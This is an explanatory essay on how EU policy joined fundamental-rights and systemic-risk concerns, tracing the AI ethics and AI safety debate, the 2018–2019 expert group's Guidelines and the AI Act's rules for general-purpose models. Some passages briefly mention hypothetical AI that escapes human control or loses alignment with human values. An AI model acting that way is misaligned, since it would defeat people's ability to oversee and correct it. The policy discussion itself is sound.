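# European "trustworthy AI": how EU policy joined fundamental rights and systemic risk

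## The two concerns in EU policy and the question of a split

"Trustworthy AI" is the European Union's term for artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and robust. An expert group that the European Commission set up in 2018 defined it this way in 2019. The official aim of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is to foster trustworthy AI, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page.

The term "trustworthy AI" covers two concerns. One is that AI already in use will violate people's fundamental rights, for instance when hiring software passes over applicants because of their sex. The other is that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control. The AI ethics community, made up of researchers and campaigners who work mainly on existing harms such as discrimination, surveillance and poor labour conditions, has mostly raised the first concern.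 The AI safety community, which works mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, has mostly raised the second. The two communities quarrelled in public in the spring of 2023, while EU legislators were still writing the AI Act. The finished law has rules for both concerns, but it is an open question whether that reduced the conflict in Brussels or only made it less visible.

### How the EU makes law

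The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents member state governments, can each amend the proposal. It becomes law only if both adopt the same text, in up to three readings, as the Council of the EU explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*. In practice, representatives of the three institutions settle most contested laws in informal meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council then formally approve the result.

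Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, during which the EU adopted the AI Act. The negotiators meet in private and work from a table with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for compromise wording. Parliament's team has to report back to its committee, but in 2018 an EU court remarked on the absence of detailed and uniform minutes. Outsiders can therefore compare each institution's opening position with the agreed text, but they can seldom tell who gave way on a point or why.

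The Charter of Fundamental Rights is the EU's bill of rights. It has six chapters, on dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice, and since December 2009 it has had the same legal value as the EU's founding treaties, according to the European Commission's *Your fundamental rights in the EU*. It generally binds only EU bodies, and member states when they are implementing EU law, according to the Library of Congress' *10th Anniversary of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2019). The Charter thus affects a company that sells hiring software mostly indirectly, through EU laws, such as the AI Act, that turn its rights into duties.

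The Act contains rules for uses of AI and separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The rules for uses ban nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. They place heavier duties on high-risk AI systems, whose uses can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting CVs or scoring credit. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. All providers of these models have duties, and providers of the most advanced ones have extra duties because of "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most advanced models that can have a significant effect on the EU market and spread through the value chain. The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan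 (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The high-risk rules will apply only from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, after an amendment that 高 (2026) described in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the difference between the two fields mostly one of emphasis. People in AI ethics study issues with present-day technology, including bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. People in AI safety study what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and how to keep such a system from pursuing goals that people do not share. Häggström, a mathematician, openly leans towards safety.

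*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared word counts in 3,555 research papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. Injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition came up almost only in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks almost only in the safety papers. But papers in both fields discussed systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

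AI safety and AI ethics researchers disagree about facts as well as differing in subject. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the conflict to the probability people assign to AI that escapes human control. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build it, while ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. They also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to prioritize those who carry the heaviest burdens. Critics from AI ethics say that safety researchers are a narrow and privileged group, take companies' claims about their technology at face value, and draw money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers answer that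 these critics dismiss catastrophe without sound arguments and often resort to insult. The paper presents these descriptions of both sides as stereotypes that help readers follow the dispute but don't describe individuals well.

The best-known clash began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They warned of losing control of civilisation, and also of propaganda and lost jobs.

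Within nine days, four researchers whose work the letter cited had objected to it, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a well-known critical paper on large language models, said the letter imposed priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Ignoring harms that were already happening, she said, was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued that AI could already worsen existential dangers without reaching human-level intelligence, by influencing decisions about nuclear war or climate change. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that short-term and long-term risks both deserved serious attention. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cited, stood by it and said it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

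The dispute had little to do with remedies. Apart from the pause itself, the signatories wanted new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic content and liability for harm caused by AI, and either community could have proposed much of that. They even asked for systems that were "robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Sharing the word "trustworthy" did not settle the dispute, because the critics objected to the order of priorities and to the people setting it.

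Häggström cites two preliminary studies that suggest attention to one concern need not reduce attention to the other. One followed several measures of attention and resources through 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained after the open letters of that spring, though other causes may explain the gain. The other was an experiment in which people who had first heard about AI safety concerns became more willing to support work on AI ethics problems. Both studies concern general interest in the subject, and places on a legal list of risks or posts in a regulator's office may be scarcer than public interest.

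Häggström also argues that the hostility is lopsided, since calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise found more rejection from the ethics side, though it was very rare on both: 1.48% of the ethics papers rejected the other field's framing outright, against 0.34% of the safety papers. Far more papers, 95.4% of the total, did not engage with the other field. That figure is less worrying than it sounds, because a language model did most of the sorting and the category includes every paper with little to say about the other field, even technical work whose authors had no reason to mention it.

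Many people belong to both communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors stayed within one field, yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both. The 51% is probably too high, because one matching keyword from each field was enough to make a paper "mixed". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a clearer example. He wrote with Stephen Cave in 2019 about the continuities between the two fields, and now chairs the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

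Many others with a stake in the AI Act belong to neither group. Bristow and colleagues name regulators, security professionals, open-source developers, start-up investors and large technology companies. Campaign groups in Brussels, though, were divided. Fenner, in *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, analysed policy and campaign documents on the Act and found that established digital rights groups stressed fundamental rights, while newer groups devoted to AI stressed existential risk. Fenner attributes the difference partly to how the groups were organised and funded. The documents are evidence that the two sets of groups asked for different things, but not that they got in each other's way.

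### Three possible answers

The split may have become less sharp. If so, both communities would have backed the same texts, and the authorities would have carried out both parts of the law. Early support alone would not be enough, because a community whose concerns were later neglected would have a new grievance. There is some sign of a common effort, as Bristow and colleagues include an open letter calling for the Act to cover general-purpose AI among their examples of cooperation across the divide.

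The split may instead have been hidden. Both sides can accept general wording about rights and safety without giving anything up. The dispute would then return whenever that wording had to become a list, a budget or a deadline, because space on a list and staff in an office are limited. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar condition in research, which they call compartmentalized coexistence. Two groups share venues, divide the work neatly and avoid the hard questions between them, with "an appearance of unity without substantive integration". They grant that this arrangement helps build broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators. In EU policy, the strongest evidence of a hidden split would be rights advocates and safety advocates pushing for opposing choices when these decisions were made. If both simply asked for a longer list, this explanation would be much weaker.

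A third possibility is that the split was secondary, and the main conflict was between supporters of regulation on one side and industry or governments on the other. Rights groups have often described their situation this way. ECNL's *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people’s rights* (2023) records that 150 organisations asked EU institutions to push back on lobbying by big technology companies when the final negotiations on the Act began in July 2023. During the later fight over amending the Act, Amnesty International's *Open Letter* accused the Commission, Council and Parliament of weakening it, and defended rights and safety together as "core fundamental rights and safety guarantees". But campaigners have reasons to name powerful opponents rather than rival campaigners, so a record of who asked for each change and who gained from it would be better evidence.

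All three answers can be partly true. Two groups can agree on a law, disagree over its annexes, and still have less influence on the outcome than a government that wants to delay the whole law. The same fact can also fit more than one answer. A joint letter against industry lobbying may mean that the split has ended, or only that a common opponent has made it less pressing. If the two groups stop arguing, they may agree, or they may have divided the issues between them. If a right disappears from a list, that is a sign of the hidden split only if safety advocates wanted it removed or wanted its place on the list. If companies got it removed, the case belongs with the conflict over regulation itself.

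### The evidence and its limits

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the question, and all have gaps. Members of the 2018–2019 expert group have published accounts alongside its drafts, but those who lost an argument have more reason to publish than those who won it. The negotiating record of 2021–2023 contains positions but few reasons. Rights groups had little opportunity for input in the Council and the trilogues, as EDRi's *Packed with loopholes* complains, so their absence from the record does not prove that they consented. The legal text sets out duties, but readers cannot learn from it who wanted them or whether anyone fulfils them. Scholarly argument can establish whether one concept can cover both concerns, but not how people in Brussels behaved. Successive versions of the Code of Practice, the voluntary 2025 document on how model providers can meet their duties, show when the wording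 changed but seldom who asked for the change. Organisations' public positions leave out whatever the signatories could not agree on. Enforcement is the strongest evidence, but there is little of it, because the Commission's powers over models are four months old and for high-risk systems there is so far only the postponement to judge.

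## The 2018–2019 expert group: drafts and members' accounts

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which defined trustworthy AI, in June 2018. It asked the group's 52 members to write ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and recommendations to EU institutions and governments on policy and investment. The members published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes nine meetings, a six-week consultation and more than 500 comments. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission and defends its work.

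The group's members disagreed about whether to warn of dangers from far more advanced AI, and about whether to draw "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow. Both disagreements bear on the relation between AI ethics and AI safety. Supporters of the warning and supporters of the red lines both lost ground, and some of them have described how it happened.

### How the Guidelines are built

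According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the official page for the final text, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness covers a system's social environment as well as its technical quality. The members included it because AI can do harm even when the people behind it mean well.

The members started from fundamental rights and worked towards practical questions. In the first of three chapters of the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), they drew four principles from the rights in the EU Charter and in international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out how a system reaches its results and who answers for them. The draft illustrates the method with the right to human dignity, which implies that every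 person has value simply as a human being. People with such value should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To make those choices about an AI system, they need enough information to give or refuse consent. Developers can build this requirement for informed consent into a product.

In the second chapter, the members turned the principles into seven requirements. The draft had ten, and four of the final seven each combine two of those ten.

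| Final requirement (April 2019) | What it covers | Matching requirements in the draft (December 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, informed choices, human supervision | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fall-back plans, accuracy, reliability | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, quality of data, access to data | Respect for privacy; data governance |
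| Transparency | Traceable and explainable decisions, telling people when they are dealing with AI | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility, participation | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, democracy | None |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, redress | Accountability |

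The draft had a separate heading for safety, which the members defined as ensuring that a system does what it is supposed to do without harming users, resources or the environment. This definition covers the safety of a product in use. A developer who followed the draft's checklist would ask whether the system could injure someone, whether anyone might misuse it, and what would happen if it gave wrong results or stopped working.

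The human oversight requirement covered some of the concerns of AI safety researchers. The members wrote in the draft that a system with more autonomy needs more testing and stricter governance, and that systems must keep behaving as intended when they receive less feedback. They also included a checklist question about a "stop button" for self-learning systems. But all of this concerned a single system and the people around it. The members believed that all existing AI was still limited to particular domains, which helps explain why they wrote no requirement for a model that is dangerous because it can do so many things.

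Rights advocates gained more from the seven requirements. Privacy and discrimination each have a heading, and fundamental rights come first under human agency. Klöver and Fanta write in *No red lines*, a press article about the Guidelines, that under the Guidelines developers should also assess how a system would affect rights such as freedom of expression before they start to build it. The AI Act later made a similar check compulsory for certain users of high-risk systems.

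The third chapter is the assessment list, a set of questions for checking each requirement. The members had planned to test it on four cases: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling in law enforcement. Smuha recounts that they ran out of time and proposed a public trial instead. Organisations tested the list between June and December 2019. In July 2020 the group presented the final version, called ALTAI, as a PDF and a prototype web tool for developers and users to fill in themselves.

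### Law, ethics and trade-offs

In the December draft, trustworthy AI had only two components, technical robustness and "ethical purpose", and the second combined fundamental rights, existing law and ethical principles. Commenters objected that this confused law with ethics and might encourage companies to offer ethical promises instead of obeying binding rules. The group asked a small legal task force to separate the two, and "lawful" became its own component. The members also distinguished more clearly between fundamental rights as moral claims and as rights that people can enforce in court.

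The group dropped beneficence, or doing good, from the draft's five principles. Its members had taken all five from AI4People, a project that condensed earlier sets of AI principles. These included the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, developed under the auspices of the Future of Life Institute, so the AI safety community had some indirect influence on the draft from the start.

Commenters also asked what developers should do when principles conflict. The members had written in the draft that there was "no set way" to deal with such trade-offs. In the final text they added that some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that nobody may balance them against other goods. They also wrote that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on the system should not go ahead in that form.

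### The longer-term concerns

Section 5 of the draft listed "critical concerns" about AI, ending with potential longer-term ones in section 5.5. In a notice above the list, the members called the section "highly controversial", said they had not agreed how far its contents were a cause for concern, and asked the public for views.

The AI HLEG's draft gave three examples. AI with subjective experience (artificial consciousness) might suffer on a large scale and have a claim to rights. Artificial moral agents would reach moral judgments by themselves and act on them, which could make it hard to keep humans responsible. A general AI that improved itself without supervision "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully built those values in. The members conceded that such scenarios might be very improbable but argued, as many proponents of AI safety research do,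 that the harm could be great enough to justify investing resources in reducing the uncertainty.

The final text, from April, has a shorter paragraph on longer-term concerns. The members moved the December draft's examples to footnote 76, where they noted that many people consider them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta are therefore wrong to write that the section "disappeared completely". They mention the footnote a few lines later but present it as all that remained. The wording they quote also differs from the official text, perhaps because their article is a translation from German. Even so, the section lost a good deal, because readers of the main text no longer learned what the feared developments were.

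Long-term risk caused more discussion than any other subject, according to Smuha, and the members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting before they adopted the Guidelines. Most accepted that someone should assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents were such risks. The final text puts the point of agreement in the paragraph and the disputed examples in the footnote. Smuha also gives this topic as the most blatant case of contradictory comments in the public consultation.

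Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum, whom they describe as an ethicist, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The journalists do not say who told them this, and they print no reply from either. Smuha mentions no threat, but writes that members' opinions on the most controversial points, including general AI, often did not divide by stakeholder group. That fits a quarrel among academics better than one between academics and companies. A threat from Dignum and Floridi would have carried weight because both had co-written the AI4People paper from which the group had taken its principles.

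If the report is accurate, it is an early case in EU policy of AI ethics scholars opposing text that AI safety advocates would have welcomed. But the text's best-known defender, Thomas Metzinger, was also an ethicist. A philosopher at the University of Mainz, he had helped write the section and was in charge of the red lines on present-day uses of AI. Neither Klöver and Fanta nor Smuha mentions anyone complaining that the section drew attention away from discrimination or surveillance. The members argued about whether the scenarios were realistic, which is the factual disagreement that Bristow and colleagues found behind much of the wider conflict.

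Häggström (2019), who was not a member of the group, recalls in the blog post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* working with Metzinger on some passages late in the process, but without success in influencing the final version. Häggström does not say what the passages were about. The post quotes Metzinger's verdict that the Guidelines had lost their real substance on "long-term risks, concrete applications, and case studies". His complaint thus covered both long-term risks and practical uses.

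### The red lines

The members originally planned a whole chapter on red lines. In slides for a meeting in Helsinki on 8 October 2018, the AI HLEG (2018) listed it as the fourth and last chapter of the Guidelines. Metzinger was to lead the work with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. The AI HLEG (2018) also set aside three hours for the red lines subgroup in the agenda for 8 November. Less than six weeks after that, the members published a draft that had no such chapter and did not contain the words "red lines".

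The dates show that the members removed the term "red lines" before the public had seen any draft. Public comments therefore cannot have been the reason, and respondents to the consultation had no red lines to defend. Klöver and Fanta report only that the term is missing from the final version, so a reader could easily conclude that the members removed it after the consultation.

The topics outlasted the term "red lines". Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that workshops had produced a list of forbidden areas, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Each area has a counterpart in section 5 of the draft, but that section presents them as concerns that call for care. For scoring in limited areas such as schools, for example, the members asked for full transparency and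 ideally a chance to opt out. Elsewhere in the draft, they wrote that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which amounts to a red line, although the draft does not call it one.

Between December and April, the concerns also moved from the chapter on ethical purpose to a closing section after all three chapters. That section also has examples of what AI can do for people.

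Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the many industry representatives had pressed to remove the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed the technology lobby association Digitaleurope. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl made sure that the text presented AI favourably and that the red lines were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists.

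In slides from March 2019, published by the European Parliament, Metzinger complained that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". Directly below, he acknowledged that there could be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off. He was referring to a rule that the members had added after the consultation, under which developers should stop in such situations. However, the Guidelines are voluntary and the rule doesn't specify any uses of AI, so developers decide for themselves when it applies.

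Digital rights campaigners also wanted red lines. In *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, Daniel Leufer of Access Now, one of the few civil society organisations in the group, says his organisation pushed for them and for regulation. By these accounts, companies and their associations resisted the red lines, while two academics led the resistance to the longer-term section. The companies' resistance supports the view that the main conflict was over regulation. Only the dispute over the longer-term section shows any sign of a split between ethics and safety.

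### Who sat in the group

Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies. Including lobby associations brings the industry total to 26, half the group. They count only four experts in ethics, and ten organisations that work on consumer protection and civil rights. Metzinger's slides show 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with four philosophers among them.

The figure of 26 may be slightly too high. Going by the affiliations in the December draft, 18 members came from companies, investment firms or consultancies and five from business associations, which makes 23. A few people are hard to classify, but industry was the largest bloc however they are counted.

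One of the 18 was Jaan Tallinn, whom the AI HLEG listed under an investment company, Ambient Sound Investment. Tallinn, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter four years later, was the clearest representative of the AI safety community in the group. No organisation devoted to AI safety had a seat, although several rights and consumer bodies did, including Access Now, BEUC and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. Neither Smuha nor Klöver and Fanta mention what Tallinn argued, and Metzinger's interest in artificial consciousness explains the longer-term section at least as well, so there is no good reason to credit that section to the safety community.

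Pachl called the group "too industry-dominated". The software company SAP was in effect represented three times, because it had its own member, belonged to Digitaleurope, and had the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, on its supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection. The slides from Helsinki partly support Pachl's view. Three of the four subgroups for the Guidelines had at least one leader from a company or a business association, and the two people in charge of the checklist came from Digitaleurope and the chemical company Bayer. The organisers offered the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture as a helpline for fact-finding. They also noted that few members had shown interest in the subgroups on the public sector and on citizens. But members' employers are an imperfect guide to what they wanted, since Bergmann, who helped draft the red lines, also came from a company.

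Smuha defends the group's composition by arguing that companies would have to put voluntary guidelines into practice. The group also adopted its documents by consensus, so no bloc could impose its views on the others. This fairly answers the worry that 23 or 26 people could outvote the rest, but not Metzinger and Pachl's actual complaint that industry got things taken out. Consensus makes additions difficult and gives any determined minority a good chance of blocking a passage, so the rule would have helped two philosophers who threatened to walk out as much as it would have helped a lobby association.

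Every member signed the Guidelines, although each had the right to publish a dissenting opinion. This is weak evidence of agreement, because according to a statement on the first page, not every member agrees with everything in them. After signing, Metzinger wrote a newspaper commentary in which he called the result a compromise "of which I am not proud" and also the best document in the world on the subject. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces parts of that article, including the claim that the Guidelines "ignore long-term risks", although the Guidelines discuss these risks in a paragraph and a footnote.

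The drafts and meeting papers show what the members changed and roughly when, but not who wanted each deletion or why. The only evidence for that is the members' own accounts. Metzinger and Pachl had lost arguments, and Smuha had helped to run the process, so they are most credible where they concede something against their own interests. Smuha, for example, confirms that general AI divided the group to the end, though she had good reason to present it as harmonious. Metzinger praises the Guidelines' basis in European fundamental values despite having good reason to condemn them. The accusation against Bonefeld-Dahl and the story about Dignum and Floridi each come from a single article.

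### Metzinger's charge of "ethics washing"

Metzinger's larger complaint was that industry was engaged in "ethics-washing", which he defined in the slides as organising and cultivating debates about ethics to delay, avoid or replace policy and regulation. Times Higher Education reported that he made the same charge to university leaders in Paris and urged universities to take the debate away from industry. He told Klöver and Fanta that politicians, too, sometimes put on a show of ethics as a substitute for rules. In the newspaper commentary he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy, and described the phrase as decoration for an investment strategy.

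Smuha replies that criticism of the Guidelines' voluntary status was misdirected, because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and expert groups cannot make binding rules. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a pause on new ones. Smuha also points to the group's policy recommendations of June 2019, its second document, in which the same 52 experts, including those from industry, called on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns in the Guidelines. They also asked the EU to consider compulsory traceability, audits and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives.

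According to Klöver and Fanta, the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the Guidelines would be late, and this benefited Digitaleurope and its member companies. In October 2018 the group had planned to present its recommendations in May 2019. It published them on 26 June, so the interruption saved or lost little time, though the members may have deliberated less as a result. The Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021, so the Guidelines did not take the place of legislation. The group's papers are not enough to establish whether any company had hoped they would.

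### From the Guidelines to the AI Act

On the day the Guidelines came out, the Commission declared its support for the seven requirements and encouraged everyone who develops or uses AI to apply them. The seven requirements did not include the longer-term concerns. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, soon used the phrase "trustworthy AI" in principles that 42 countries adopted in May 2019. Several members of the expert group had also advised the OECD, which makes the shared wording less surprising.

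The Commission then published a White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020. Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, reviewed it two months later in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They were glad that the Commission was "holding firm to the ideal of 'trustworthiness'". They thought its strongest proposal was to require high-risk AI to pass an assessment before it could be sold in Europe. But they thought it was a mistake to limit this requirement to high-risk sectors, because an application can easily move from one sector to another. They also found almost no ethics in the document and nothing on autonomous weapons.

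The two philosophers also complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results and that members had learned of the White Paper from the press. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They were not neutral, since the Commission had also passed over the group's request for 720 new professorships in AI ethics. Their review still shows how the meaning of "trustworthy AI" was changing. The Guidelines had made it a voluntary aim for developers, but in the White Paper the Commission was starting to tie it to checks that sellers would have to pass.

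The Commission completed that shift in April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act as a legal framework for trustworthy AI. Recital 27 of the final Act, in the explanatory text before the articles, cites the 2019 Guidelines and lists the seven requirements as non-binding principles. Some of the old red lines came back as law, most clearly the ban on social scoring. The examples in footnote 76 did not carry over directly into the Act, and the 2021 proposal contained no separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

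## How general-purpose AI entered the law, 2021–2023

In April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI by its uses. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, cites the Commission's estimate that high-risk uses would make up no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications. A company that only trained a model for others to build on had very few obligations. Under one recital, suppliers of "pre-trained models" were expected to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that made products from them. Kutterer says the Commission mostly had in mind narrow models trained for a single task, such as classifying images.

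Over the next two and a half years, legislators first tried to exempt general-purpose AI, then gave its developers duties, and finally singled out the most capable models as a source of "systemic risk".

### The Council exempts general-purpose AI, then includes it

The Council's presidency, which rotates among EU governments every six months, drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia circulated the first compromise text on the AI Act on 29 November 2021. In its cover note to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the presidency explained that under a new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose AI system "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act, because such systems had no "intended purpose". The accompanying recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021),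 defined them as systems for functions such as speech recognition, translation and answering questions. If a company used such a system in a high-risk application, the exemption ended and the duties fell on that company.

The exemption followed from the Act's design. Under EU product-safety law, a manufacturer's duties depend on what the product is for, and a language model can have hundreds of uses. In the same text, Slovenia tightened another rule by extending the planned ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies.

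The French presidency took the opposite view. On 13 May 2022 it proposed to delete Article 52a and add Articles 4a to 4c, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The new articles would have placed some of the high-risk duties on providers of general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". A provider could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in the instructions, as Wang (2025) points out in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, a Peking University undergraduate thesis that follows the rules from draft to draft.

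In September 2022 the Czech presidency changed Article 4b to let the Commission decide later how the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The presidency told the other governments that the change was meant to tailor the Act's requirements (Council of the EU, 2022). Kutterer thinks the delay avoided a clash between governments whose views were moving apart. Providers who ruled out high-risk uses remained exempt unless they had good reason to expect misuse. The Council unanimously adopted this position, which brought general-purpose AI into the Act, on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most of the public had heard of general-purpose AI.

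### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Parliament was slower, so its members had time to react to ChatGPT. Early in 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to treat AI that wrote complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, reported the exchange in *Byte by byte* in November 2023. The negotiators dropped the idea and turned to "foundation models", a term that Stanford University researchers had coined for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

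On 14 June 2023, Parliament adopted its position, which added Article 28b. The article would have required providers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment, involve independent experts, use suitable training data, and document any risks they could not remove. Providers of generative models would also have had to tell people that content came from AI, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. Wang notes that open-source developers got no exemption, and providers could no longer avoid the obligations by ruling out high-risk uses.

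Parliament also wanted all AI systems and foundation models to follow six general principles, which were the expert group's seven requirements from 2019 without accountability. Parliament's version put fundamental rights and safety in one list of risks, and its duties applied to every foundation model, however capable. Even so, Sarah Chander of the digital rights network EDRi complained that Parliament covered such models only "to a limited extent" and had earlier considered much broader rules.

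### What safety and ethics advocates asked for

The Future of Life Institute, the safety organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, opened a Brussels office in mid-2021 with a team of three. According to a NEWS.am summary of a Politico article, its donors included Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin. Some people in Brussels worried that the institute would distract from more pressing problems. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, found its staff "rather pragmatic" and said they "raise a lot of good points" but sometimes worried too much about technology. Zenner was not neutral, because Voss had already proposed a definition of general-purpose AI close to the institute's own.

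The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) contains draft articles, again numbered 4a to 4c. Providers would have had to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks, register their systems in an EU database and pass an outside assessment before release. The proposals went further than the French text of the same month, which covered only systems that might serve high-risk uses. The institute's staff mentioned that the presidency was already considering a move to Article 4a, so the shared numbering doesn't show that France copied the institute.

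The institute's reasons in 2022 resembled those of AI ethics groups. Its staff cited a language model's bias against Muslims, leaks of personal data, extremist content and a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide. They also warned that small European firms would carry the burden of making American models comply with the law, an argument they took from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI. They wrote nothing about human extinction or loss of control. They may have cared about all these harms, or they may have picked the arguments most likely to persuade legislators. Mark Brakel, who directed the institute's European policy, discussed present and future harms together. He described plane crashes caused by an autopilot that nobody could overrule as "AI safety failures today" and warned that harms might grow with more powerful systems.

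The two communities had some direct contact. In 2022 a member of the institute's EU team said it coordinated with other technology NGOs in Brussels and had backed a statement on the AI Act in which EDRi addressed bias, discrimination and fairness. The institute also published a civil-society letter on general-purpose AI in October 2022.

In April 2023, weeks after the pause letter, the AI Now Institute published a policy brief with researchers from the AI ethics community, including Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation. More than 50 people and organisations signed it. Its main point was that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and that legislators must not exempt it. The brief argued that companies that build on a model cannot fix problems caused by its developer's choices of data and design. It also argued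 that if the law regulated only the final application, the developer would profit without sharing the responsibility.

In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) set out the Future of Life Institute's demands for the final negotiations in *FLI Position Paper*. Their list of dangers still began with discrimination, but by then they were also warning that AI could help small groups make chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and that technical failures of alignment might lead models to cause unintended harm.

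| | AI Now Institute and co-authors, April 2023 | Brakel and Uuk, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI | A wide range of general-purpose AI, not only chatbots | All general-purpose AI, including foundation models |
| Main harms | Harms already demonstrated, which spread to many applications | Discrimination, disinformation, weapons, alignment failures |
| Who is responsible | Developers, throughout the product's life | Mostly developers, with some duties for companies that use their models |
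| Legal disclaimers | Must not free developers from responsibility | Delete the Council's exemption for providers who rule out high-risk uses |
| Checks | Broad consultation on methods, no narrow tests | Outside certification before release, checks on customers |

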